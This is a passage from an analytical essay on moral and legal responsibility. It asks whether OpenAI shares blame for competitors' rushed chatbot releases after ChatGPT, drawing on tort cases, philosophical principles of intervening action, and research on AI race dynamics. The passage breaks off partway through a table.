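The case with facts closest to the rush is also from California. On 16 July 1970, KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station popular with teenagers, sent a disc jockey called The Real Don Steele around the area in a red car and broadcast where he was going. The first listener to find him and meet some condition, such as answering a question, won a cash prize. Robert Sentner, who was 17, and Marsha Baime, who was 19, both reached a cinema too late for one prize and separately decided to follow Steele to his next stop. They competed for position behind him at speeds of up to 80 miles an hour, until one of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed its only occupant. Sentner stopped to tell a police officer about the accident, then drove on, found Steele and collected a prize.

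A jury awarded the dead man's wife and children $300,000 against Baime and the station, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict against KHJ. The station had argued that it was entitled to assume that other people would drive carefully. Mosk (1975), writing for the court in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc*, answered that people may not assume this when they should expect the opposite. If an act is negligent because people are likely to react to it in a certain way, their reaction does not protect the person who provoked it.

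KHJ also pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. Mosk replied that, by this argument, the first victims of any danger would never be compensated. A critic of OpenAI can use the same reply, because in November 2022 there had been no earlier race to release chatbots for anyone to learn from. But Steele had some warning, since he had noticed cars following him from stop to stop.

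KHJ wanted more listeners and did not want a crash, much as OpenAI wanted users and had no evident wish for a rush. The comparison fails in other ways. KHJ invented the chase, made speed the way to win it and kept urging listeners on, while OpenAI offered Google no prize for being quick. The drivers were teenagers with moments to decide, whereas Google's executives had nearly sixteen weeks and a legal department to consult. The man who died was only using the road, but Bard's first users had signed up for what Google called an experiment.

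Goldberg and Zipursky think KHJ was liable because it had made the drivers part of its own broadcast. Despite some broad wording in the court's opinion, they do not think the case is about expectable reactions. They call it "barely distinguishable from a drag-racing case" such as *Bierczynski*, where the racers shared one enterprise. They prefer the reasoning of Justice Files of the court below, who wrote that the youths chasing the car "became performers in a show". On their reading, the decision does not help someone who wants to hold a company responsible for an independent competitor.

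Microsoft's event in February 2023 looks more like the contest than OpenAI's launch does, because Nadella openly wanted to provoke Google. But Google was not a participant in Microsoft's event, and it was already hurrying to release Bard.

### Racing drivers

American courts have disagreed over whether a driver in an illegal race is responsible when his rival's bad driving causes a death. In Pennsylvania, a driver named Root accepted a challenge from another driver, Hall, to race at night on a rural highway. They drove at 70 to 90 miles an hour where the limit was 50. Root was in front when the road narrowed to two lanes before a bridge. Hall pulled out to overtake and hit an oncoming truck head-on. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter for Hall's death.

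In *Commonwealth v. Root*, the state's chief justice, Jones (1961), wrote the opinion overturning the conviction. He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a racer cut sharply in front of another car and forced it into a tree. Root had not forced Hall to swerve. In Jones's view, a homicide conviction requires a more direct cause than a claim for damages does. He added that Root would have escaped liability even under the civil standard, because Hall knew how dangerous the race was and recklessly chose to swerve anyway.

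Justice Eagen dissented in terms that Feinberg could have accepted. He called Hall's driving "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation" and said that Root knew Hall would try to pass as soon as he thought he saw a chance.

Iowa's Supreme Court sided with Eagen in 1982. Two years earlier, Michael McFadden and Matthew Sulgrove had raced through traffic in Des Moines. Sulgrove lost control at about 80 miles an hour, crossed the median and struck an oncoming car, killing himself and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger. McFadden's car touched neither vehicle. The trial judge found him guilty of involuntary manslaughter for both deaths, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Allbee (1982), in *State v. McFadden*, rejected the Pennsylvania court's stricter standard. He thought requiring both foreseeability and recklessness would prevent unjust convictions, and he did not accept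 that a death in a street race is a freak accident. Iowa's judges have since adopted part of the Third Restatement's test in criminal cases, according to a later Iowa Courts opinion.

McFadden argued that Sulgrove had already been driving fast and recklessly before they met, so the crash would have happened without him. The court found enough evidence that competing with McFadden had made Sulgrove faster and more reckless. A critic who concedes that Microsoft was already in a hurry can similarly answer that ChatGPT still contributed to the rush if it made Microsoft hurry more. The evidence that it did so is much weaker than the evidence about Sulgrove, whom several witnesses watched.

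McFadden also said that he had dropped out of the race before the crash. Allbee accepted that this could matter if a racer slowed down and his rival saw it and carried on. But McFadden had at most about thirteen seconds in which to withdraw, and Allbee quoted an Oregon judgment that a racer cannot "turn his liability off like a light switch". OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft to go more slowly with Bing, which was a sort of attempt to slow the race. Google, however, had no way of knowing about that advice, and OpenAI did not visibly slow down. It announced GPT-4 a week before Bard opened to the public.

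Neither case fits a product launch very well. Racing on a public road is dangerous and illegal, so it is clear what Root and McFadden did wrong, whereas releasing a chatbot is lawful and often useful. Both men had also joined a race with the other driver, while Google and OpenAI had no understanding with each other. And a driver can win a race only by going faster, but a company can overtake a competitor by releasing a better product later.

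On the other hand, the people whom the chatbot rush put at risk were mostly outside the companies, like Faith Ellis, whereas Pennsylvania's court cleared Root of manslaughter in the death of a man who had chosen to race. Jones's remark about civil claims helps OpenAI's defenders more than his ruling on manslaughter does, since Google too knew of the danger and went ahead. But he made the remark only to support a decision about a criminal conviction, and Eagen argued that Jones had quoted just half of the rule he was applying. Under the other half, the first wrongdoer stays responsible if the second becomes aware of the danger too late to avoid an accident.

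### The objection from ordinary competition

Feinberg's principle seems to make far too many people responsible. Nearly every successful product gives competitors a reason to hurry, and some will hurry carelessly. Suppose a company sells the first good electric van, and a competitor rushes out another with a battery that catches fire. Companies have rushed out unsafe products before, so the fires could have been expected. It would be absurd to blame the first company for them. It would also be unfair, because the more careless its competitors were, the longer it would have to keep a good van off the market.

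KHJ's lawyers made a similar objection, warning that a department store would become liable to customers who hurt themselves rushing to a "while-they-last" sale. Mosk said that any haste at a sale is an "incidental and unavoidable" result of a shortage of goods, whereas KHJ had set out to create a "competitive scramble". OpenAI's launch is much more like the sale than like KHJ's contest.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that, by the Restatement's logic, a man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable when the friend runs somebody over. They say a woman could also be liable for meeting a date in a bar where her jealous ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks, if the ex-boyfriend turns up and beats the date. American courts have rejected similar claims, as well as one against a fertiliser company whose product terrorists had made into a bomb.

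A critic can reply that people are not responsible for a reaction they provoke merely because others could expect it. Their own act must also have been wrong because it risked that reaction. The van company did nothing wrong, since its product was useful, the risk that its competitor would commit battery was small, and it could hardly have avoided that risk except by not selling vans. KHJ's contest was wrong because it invited reckless driving for some entertainment and advertising revenue, and the station could have entertained people without a car chase. An innovator is therefore to blame for a harm it might provoke only if that harm is likely and grave enough to outweigh the good its product does, given what it could have done instead.

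This reply answers the electric van example, but it may be circular. OpenAI's critic says that the launch was wrong because of what Google might decide, while its defender says that OpenAI had no business worrying about that. The principle that responsibility extends to the risks that made an act wrong can't settle the dispute, because the two disagree about which risks those were. Goldberg and Zipursky make a related complaint about the Restatement, which is that saying an injury falls outside the risk may only be a way of saying that somebody else chose to take it.

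The critic needs a reason for thinking the launch wrong that does not already assume OpenAI was responsible for Google's choices. One might be that OpenAI, which said it wanted to learn from users, could have done so more safely by inviting a limited number of them, as Google had done with LaMDA. But a small trial would have taught it less, and a great many people who found ChatGPT useful would have had to wait. Whether a small trial would still have been better depends on how likely and how harmful a rush seemed beforehand. A trial was probably not worth these drawbacks if a rush would mean only a few months of unreliable chatbots, but it seems worth them if a rush would make the companies building ever more powerful systems less careful for years.

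The faults in ChatGPT may be another reason to blame OpenAI. If the van company had skipped the battery tests and sold thousands of vans, its competitors would have learned that customers did not much mind. Skipping tests is wrong partly because it makes it harder for everyone else to keep doing them. ChatGPT's success likewise showed Google that people would put up with a chatbot that made things up, if Pichai's remark about the window means what it seems to. A more accurate ChatGPT would have given Google just as much reason to hurry, but Google would have found it harder to release something unreliable alongside it. This is the most promising version of the critic's case, because it connects what was wrong with ChatGPT to what went wrong at Google. But it relies on what Google's leaders later said or hoped, and OpenAI can answer that it admitted ChatGPT's faults from the start.

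### A host and a drunken guest

Even with that restriction, courts often refuse to go as far as the reply does. In *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), a couple gave a New Year's party where guests brought their own alcohol. One guest, Desmond Desormeaux, drove away with perhaps three times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood and crashed into another car. He killed one person and badly injured three, among them Zoe Childs, who sued the hosts. The risk that guests will drive home drunk is what could make hosting such a party careless. The Supreme Court of Canada still unanimously rejected her claim, saying that a guest "does not park his autonomy at the door".

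Goldberg and Zipursky explain decisions like this by asking whether the first person's act would have been dangerous if everyone else had behaved well. A driver who crashes and leaves her car jutting into the road endangers people whatever others do, so she stays liable when a second careless driver hits the wreck and bounces off it into a pedestrian. Giving a party or selling a gun is dangerous only because somebody else may do wrong. In those cases, they argue, courts usually want something more before holding the first person liable, such as a shared enterprise or a special duty to protect the victim or control the wrongdoer.

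ChatGPT could mislead its own users whatever Google did, but it could lead to a careless release of Bard only if Google was careless. OpenAI had no shared enterprise with Google and no duty to supervise it. If anyone sued OpenAI for damages over Bard, these facts would give it a very strong defence.

But people can blame OpenAI without suing it, and Goldberg and Zipursky say they are writing only about liability in tort. They treat people's moral duties to avoid enabling others to do wrong as a separate question. Most people would think badly of a host who cheerfully let a guest who could barely stand drive home, whether or not the host owed the victims any money.

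The court in *Childs* also had a narrower reason for its decision. One of the hosts had asked Desormeaux whether he was fit to drive, he had said yes, and there was no evidence that the hosts knew or should have known otherwise. What a host could have known matters to blame at least as much as to damages. In November 2022 Google looked like the most cautious company in the field, so OpenAI had less reason to expect it to rush.

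### When a competitor announces its response

Special knowledge of how someone will react seems most certain when they have announced it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, revised its policy on models that could pose catastrophic risks. It promised to delay such models as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. A competitor that catches up with Anthropic can therefore expect to weaken that commitment.

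Suppose a competitor does catch up, and Anthropic then releases a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back. By Feinberg's principle, the release does little to reduce the competitor's blame, because it was about as expectable as a reaction can be. By Hart and Honoré's test, it reduces that blame a great deal, because Anthropic worked out its position in advance and acted on it with full knowledge. Advance notice makes a choice both easier to expect and more plainly deliberate, so the two views disagree most in cases like this.

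Feinberg's principle can't fully explain such cases. Suppose a restaurant owner puts a notice in his window saying that if anyone opens a restaurant across the road, he will stop cleaning his kitchen. Anyone who opens one can now expect a dirty kitchen, but the notice doesn't make the dirt the newcomer's fault. If it did, people could escape responsibility for almost anything by announcing it in advance. The owner is also unlike the victim in *Field*, whose tormentor had spent months wearing down his confidence in his own mind. The owner can take down the notice whenever he likes, and Anthropic can rewrite its policy, as it had just done.

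After an announcement, the newcomer can't claim he had no idea. If the threatened harm is only a few cases of food poisoning, he may reasonably open anyway and leave the owner responsible for his kitchen. If it is a catastrophe that would hurt thousands of strangers, he has a strong reason to reconsider, however unreasonable the owner is being. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic harms.

Competitors can predict less from Anthropic's conditional commitment to delay than it may seem. If Anthropic lost its lead, it would no longer be committed to delay, but it would not have to release anything. The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, which a competitor can only guess.

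In 2022, Google had published nothing like this for OpenAI to go on. Companies that launch models now know far more about how their competitors behave under pressure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI laboratories "succumb to the incentives". Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so he has reason to put it strongly. But a company that sets off a rush today could not claim to be surprised, partly because it has seen what followed ChatGPT.

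## What OpenAI could have expected in November 2022

Whether OpenAI shares the blame for a response it provoked depends largely on what it could have expected when it released ChatGPT. Suppose a man drills into a shared wall at seven on a Sunday morning and wakes his neighbours. If he never thought of them but a sensible person would have, waking them was foreseeable. If he thought of them and drilled anyway, he foresaw it. If he drilled in order to wake them, he intended it. Most people would blame him in all three cases, and most of all if he intended it.

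Microsoft wanted Google to react, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did. The dispute about OpenAI is therefore whether it foresaw the rush or should have.

It was easier to foresee that Google would hurry than that it would relax its reviews. A newspaper that learns a competitor has the same story will probably print sooner, but it may still have a lawyer check the article for libel. To expect Google to relax its reviews as well, OpenAI needed a reason to think that competition weakens safety work, and its own staff had published one.

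### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. ChatGPT invented facts and was not late-stage AGI, so the promise did not apply to it, but OpenAI clearly knew that a race could leave too little time for precautions.

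A year later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019), by three OpenAI researchers, explained how this could happen. It imagines several companies building a similar product, each of which would rather finish first than second. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, it becomes more likely to win, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending to catch up. All of them may end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products.

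They also worked out when a company should take care. Let *p* be the probability, in the company's opinion, that its competitor will take proper care. The company's payoff is *a* if both take care, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the competitor does, and *d* if neither does. Taking care is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2. Taking care is then the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A company that is 80 per cent sure its competitor will take care should do the same. If the competitor then releases something that looks hasty, and the company's confidence falls to 50 per cent, it should cut corners, even though it values safety as much as before. With other numbers, cutting corners is better whatever the competitor does, so a hasty launch wouldn't change the company's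 choice by lowering its confidence. Nobody outside Google knows which of these situations Google thought it was in.

OpenAI would deny that it cut its safety work to get ChatGPT out. But Askell and colleagues also argued that competition tends to reduce spending on safety, even before anyone cheats, because it makes speed more valuable. They expected the problem to be worse when the leading companies were close together. OpenAI and Google were close, since Google already had LaMDA.

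Their paper also weakens the comparison between ChatGPT and an electric van whose maker is not to blame for a competitor's faulty copy. They asked why drug companies, which also gain by being early, do not race each other into selling unsafe drugs. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive, which limits how far standards can fall. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is. The van company can assume that somebody will stop its competitor from skipping the battery tests, but OpenAI's own researchers had told it not to assume this about chatbots.

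The paper is limited as evidence. Askell and colleagues said they were analyzing "more pessimistic scenarios", not making predictions. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admitted that later entrants often do better. They did not discuss how Google would respond to a chatbot.

The company did not necessarily know what three of its researchers knew, but a properly working firm passes on what its staff know. Brundage was still at OpenAI in March 2022, when he was the lead author of a post on what it had learned from releasing language models. Whoever approved ChatGPT could have asked him how competitors might react. OpenAI therefore knew in general that competition could erode safety work, though it may not have connected this with a research preview.

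### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

All seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had worked at OpenAI, many in senior positions. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So, months before ChatGPT came out, people with much the same background as OpenAI's managers had considered releasing a chatbot first, seen a danger in it, and waited. This is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

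Anthropic's decision to wait is weaker evidence that OpenAI foresaw anything. Anthropic published its reasons only after the rush had begun, when having waited looked admirable. As a young company with no consumer product, it may have had more ordinary reasons to wait, such as the cost of running a public chatbot. Its stated concern was speeding up AI progress, and it did not mention other companies' pre-release reviews. Someone could share that concern without expecting Google to lower the pass mark in its fairness reviews.

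Anthropic has since become less willing to hold back alone. In 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained why it had weakened its safety policy, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. This may prove that even cautious companies give way to competition, but nobody could have known that in 2022, when Anthropic, the available example of a cautious company, had not given way.

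### A low-key research preview

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is that its staff did not expect ChatGPT to be nearly as successful as it was. The account Willison quotes, in which many employees failed to notice the launch, also describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million within days. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, later told MIT Technology Review that he had expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

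People who expect at most 100,000 users have little reason to think that Google will reorganise itself in response. OpenAI had made bigger announcements before without starting a rush. It had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020, and in April 2022 it previewed DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Google announced its own picture generator a few weeks after DALL·E 2 but did not release it to the public. It had been similarly cautious with its chatbots, so anyone predicting Google's behaviour from its record would have expected it to respond with an impressive research paper rather than a public release.

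The betting pool doesn't settle what OpenAI could have expected, though. Staff were guessing the most likely outcome, but someone responsible for a launch should also consider unlikely but serious ones. The guesses also came from employees having fun, not from the managers who approved the release.

Those managers may have been thinking about competition a lot. In the same account for The Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and then told staff in November to launch one within weeks. Anthropic was deliberately holding its chatbot back. Hao and Warzel's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had other reasons to launch, including the data it would collect from users. But if the report is right, OpenAI had itself hurried out a chatbot because of a competitor, so its managers could almost certainly imagine another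 company doing the same.

But a start-up with a few hundred employees and no search business to protect can launch something in two weeks and apologise afterwards. OpenAI's managers could have known the temptation to hurry from their own experience and still expected Google to resist it for the sake of its reputation.

### The forecasts in the GPT-4 system card

By March 2023 OpenAI was writing explicitly about the danger of a race. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. One section covers "acceleration risk", the risk that racing would lead to "a decline in safety standards", spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before launching it.

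OpenAI also hired forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

The forecasts do not show that OpenAI had expert advice about races when it released ChatGPT, and they are not evidence of what it expected in November. OpenAI did not say when the forecasters gave their answers. It had been working on its plans for releasing GPT-4 since early August 2022, so the forecasts could date from before ChatGPT or from well after Google's code red. If they came after, the forecasters had just watched a race begin and deserve little credit for predicting one. Either way, they were considering a more powerful model than the one behind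 ChatGPT.

In the same section, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned from recent deployments" that publicizing a product quietly may do little to reduce acceleration, particularly when the product makes new abilities easy for people to use. It did not name the deployments, but it probably meant ChatGPT, which fits the description better than anything else OpenAI had released.

The remark could mean that OpenAI kept the launch of ChatGPT quiet partly to avoid provoking its competitors, in which case it foresaw the danger and took a precaution that failed. It could also mean that OpenAI did not want to oversell an unfinished product and noticed the effect on competitors only afterwards. On the first reading, the quiet launch is evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger, although its defenders cite the launch as evidence that it had no idea what would happen. That reading would not make OpenAI look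 much worse, since trying to reduce a foreseen danger is better than doing nothing about it.

Whatever OpenAI knew in November, it had clearly considered the danger by 14 March 2023, when it launched GPT-4 without waiting another six months. It may have had good reasons, because the forecasters were predicting only the effect on acceleration, and a longer delay would also have had drawbacks. But Bard opened to the public a week later, and some of the pressure on Google that spring came from a launch whose effect on competitors OpenAI had studied. Microsoft had also already released an early version of GPT-4 to Bing's testers, so the six months of preparation did not protect them.

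### The Toner report

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a report that criticised the launch. She wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University where she also worked. The report examined how governments and companies could show that they mean what they say about AI through "costly signals", which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through.

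One of their examples was Claude. They argued that by holding it back until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They classed this as a commitment with "installment costs", meaning sacrifices that the sender keeps making later, in this case giving up the chance to be first.

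The report is useful as the opinion of someone who knew both the company and the field. But the passage is about what the launch seemed to have caused, which Toner and her colleagues hedged with "appeared". They did not say that OpenAI expected the corner-cutting or should have expected it.

According to the New York Times, Sam Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the report, which he thought was dangerous for OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper. The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. Altman's reported objection was to the damage a director's criticism could do. He may also have thought the criticism was false, but we can't tell from the email or the reprimand what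 he expected in November 2022.

Toner was already a director in November 2022 and might have asked how competitors would respond. If Zilis's testimony about the board's concern is accurate, OpenAI's managers launched ChatGPT without giving the directors a chance to ask. In that case, OpenAI has a weak defense in saying that nobody raised the danger, because it didn't consult the people most likely to raise it.

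### An experiment with an imaginary race

Fernández Domingos and Han later tested whether competition makes people take more risks in a game modelled on an AI race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Pairs of players acted as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both chose at the same time between "safe" development, which moved a player forward one step, and "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who went furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2.

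Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback that wiped out the player's earnings from the race. The risk grew with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent and people facing 60 per cent both chose unsafe development roughly 56 per cent of the time. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64 per cent. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices in the race.

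The researchers also looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the type of model they had originally planned to use, however, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The data do not firmly support the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The evidence that players copy an opponent's unsafe choice is much stronger. In one of the two fullest models, when both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in the other model (p = 0.113). Among players who had themselves just chosen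 unsafe development, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again.

The game is also hard to apply to Google. A player who was certain to lose risked nothing by choosing unsafe development, whereas Google could have badly damaged its reputation by releasing a poor chatbot from behind. The players were individuals deciding within two minutes for a few pounds, without reviewers who might object or customers they might hurt. They could also see exactly which choice their opponent had made, while Google could see that ChatGPT was popular but not how thoroughly OpenAI had tested it.

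The copying effect fits the argument that Askell and colleagues made in 2019, and it gives some support to the idea that matching a competitor's risks is an ordinary human reaction. It can't show that OpenAI expected this reaction in November 2022, since the researchers began collecting data in June 2024.

### Guarding against hindsight

Recent expert ratings of the risk from AI races are weak evidence of how things looked before ChatGPT's release, because the experts had spent three years watching what followed it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and let them see each other's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts rated competition between developers as severe as any other risk, at 3.49 out of 5. They thought that, without new precautions, it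 had about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years.

A fair judgment of OpenAI has to account for how uncertain a rush was in November 2022. For Google to rush, ChatGPT had to become a sensation, Google had to respond within months by releasing something, and it had to relax its checks to do so. Suppose a well-informed person would have given the first a chance of one in ten, and each of the others a chance of one in two if the one before it happened. The chance of all three is then one in forty. These numbers are guesses, and someone who took the 2019 paper seriously might put the chance that Google would relax its checks higher. But it is hard to conclude from what people knew at the time that a rush was likely.

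A builder who knew his scaffolding had a one-in-forty chance of falling into the street would be expected to do something about it. By that standard, the rush was foreseeable as a real possibility, and OpenAI had better reason than most companies to see it, because its own staff had described how competition weakens safety work. It could easily have discussed the possibility with Brundage or the board. There is no public record that it did, but OpenAI has not published its discussions before the launch, and the remark about quiet publicity leaves open the possibility that someone there had thought of it.

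## Whether a later decider's blame reduces the initiator's

Suppose OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT without asking how its competitors might respond. Its defenders can still argue that Google and Microsoft were more careless, and that their blame leaves little for OpenAI. Google pressed its reviewers to approve products faster, and Microsoft reportedly released Bing chat after OpenAI had advised it to slow down.

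The view that Microsoft's and Google's free choices reduce OpenAI's blame could rest on the legal rule that a later wrongdoer sometimes takes over all the responsibility. It could instead rest on the idea that every harm carries a limited amount of blame, so any blame assigned to Google can't also be assigned to OpenAI. People who make the argument seldom say which they mean, and the two ideas face different objections.

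### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought a later wrongdoer could take over all the responsibility, in morality as well as in law. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), he imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a distant city with a nuclear bomb unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought Abrams should refuse, even if thousands of people died.

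But the people in the city also have a right to life, so Gewirth had to explain why Abrams would not be violating it. He considered three familiar answers and found none of them good enough as it stood. The first is that Abrams does not intend anyone in the city to die, but a manufacturer who puts a carcinogen in food doesn't intend any deaths either, and is still responsible for them. The second is that Abrams would only be letting people die, but so would someone who could throw a rope to a drowning man and doesn't. The third is that Abrams owes his mother respect, but letting the people in the city die when he could prevent it is hardly respectful to them.

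Gewirth thought the missing element was the terrorists' own decision. According to his "principle of the intervening action", A is not morally responsible for a harm to C if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and intends the harm or recklessly causes it. His reasons were that B's act is the more direct cause and that it, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs. *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of Pomona College class notes, explains that nothing Abrams does is enough to blow up the city, because that happens only if the terrorists take steps to do it.

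Gewirth also applied the principle to Martin Luther King Jr. Critics told King that he was responsible for the riots and deaths that followed the civil rights demonstrations he led. Gewirth replied that King's opponents were responsible because their intervention produced the violence.

In Google's case the principle gives much the same result as Moore's version of the legal rule, because both require the later actor to be at least reckless. It would probably clear OpenAI of blame for Google's weaker reviews but not for Bard's errors.

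Gewirth's principle would clear OpenAI of blame over Bing chat more easily than the legal versions would, because he stated no exception for people who act in concert or for a later actor whose motive came from the initiator. If Microsoft was reckless, his principle would clear OpenAI completely, even though OpenAI's own model wrote the replies. A burglar who handed a loaded gun to a trigger-happy accomplice could use the same defense.

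### Objections to Gewirth's principle

King's example supports the principle less than it seems to. King was right to demonstrate, so he was not to blame for the violence even if his opponents' choices did not relieve him of responsibility. A case where the initiator is at fault would be a better test. Suppose a man leads a march through a hostile town because he wants a riot, and he gets one. The rioters know what they are doing and intend the damage, so by Gewirth's principle the man is not responsible for any of it, which can't be right.

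Gewirth's point about sufficiency doesn't help much either. The last thing needed for an outcome is always sufficient once everything else is in place. If ten people each put a brick on a shelf and it collapses under the tenth, that brick was enough only because the other nine were already there. Likewise, Google's decision was enough to produce an early Bard, but Google made it because of ChatGPT.

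In *Gewirth's absolutism*, Michael Green (2007) tested Gewirth's principle by asking whether it would give the right result if Abrams refused a much less important demand. Suppose the terrorists want him to honk his car horn. He refuses, and they destroy the city. By Gewirth's principle, Abrams has no responsibility for the deaths, yet almost everyone would think he had done something dreadful.

Gewirth himself accepted that if someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a fairly unimportant promise, we should break it. He could say this is because we have a duty to rescue the hostages, as we do the drowning man. But if we would be to blame for failing to rescue them, the killer's free choice does not remove our responsibility.

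One way to avoid this problem is to apply the principle only where giving in would violate somebody's rights. An objection in other class notes from Pomona College is that if the principle gives wrong answers about responsibility in other cases, it is unclear why anyone should trust it when rights are involved.

Green also asked what happens if Abrams gives in and tortures his mother to death, intentionally and with full knowledge of the circumstances. His act comes between the terrorists' threat and her death, so Gewirth's wording seems to imply that the terrorists are not responsible for killing her. Requiring that the later actor not be under coercion would avoid this result, and the legal versions of the rule do require it.

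There is still something sensible behind the principle. Gewirth quoted the philosopher Philippa Foot, who pointed out that if Abrams had to kill his mother to save the city, anyone could get us to do wrong by threatening to do something worse. That is a good reason not to blame Abrams, who could satisfy the terrorists only by committing an atrocity. It excuses OpenAI much less, because OpenAI could have reduced the risk of a rush without wronging anyone. A limited trial would have had drawbacks, but no moral principle forbade OpenAI to accept them.

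### Nozick's bucket

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". If one man plans a murder and talks another into committing it, the killer's guilt doesn't reduce the planner's.

Michael Zimmerman, another American philosopher, developed the point in two 1985 papers. In "Sharing Responsibility" he objected that talk of sharing responsibility suggests that each person's portion shrinks as more people join in, and he denied that it ever does. In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" he argued that a later person's choice has no special power to reduce an earlier person's responsibility. He suggested that people may think otherwise because it is often hard to foresee or control what others will do. That difficulty does reduce responsibility, but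 an unpredictable storm would reduce it just as much.

Suppose two people, unaware of each other, each put a fatal dose of poison in the same cup of coffee. Either would have been fully responsible for the death if he had acted alone, and it would be strange if the other's act halved his responsibility. If responsibility divided like that, a poisoner could reduce his guilt to a tenth by recruiting nine others.

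Zimmerman may have gone too far in denying that there is ever any reduction. Some philosophers who agree with him about the bucket point out that a person's own contribution can be larger or smaller. If each poisoner had put in only half a fatal dose, the death would be only partly each one's doing. The same would be true if the rest of the poison had come from a contaminated pipe, so each is less responsible because he contributed less, not because someone else is guilty.

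ChatGPT left Google a reasonable alternative to rushing, so OpenAI contributed to Google's haste but did not determine it. If Google had been unable to wait, OpenAI would be more responsible for the haste and Google less to blame for it. Both judgements would change because ChatGPT had left Google less choice, not because blame had moved from one company to the other.

Blomberg goes further than Nozick's remark in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*. He argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, in a way that causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act, though not necessarily the only one who is. Google may well have been fully responsible for Bard, but it doesn't follow that nobody else was responsible.

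Blomberg's argument counts against the general claim in step (3) that a free choice always relieves the initiator of responsibility for what follows. It does not show that OpenAI was fully to blame for Bard, because OpenAI had no evident intention of making Google hurry.

### Blame as shares and as separate scores

Suppose a critic scores each company from 0 to 100 for its part in the rush, looking only at what that company did, knew and could have done instead. In this invented example, OpenAI gets 30, Google 40 and Microsoft 30. The scores happen to add up to 100, so they are also each company's percentage share of the blame.

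New evidence then shows that Google behaved much worse than the critic had thought, so the critic raises Google's score to 90. The evidence doesn't concern OpenAI or Microsoft. The scores now add up to 150, so the critic has to divide each one by 150 to turn them back into shares.

| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
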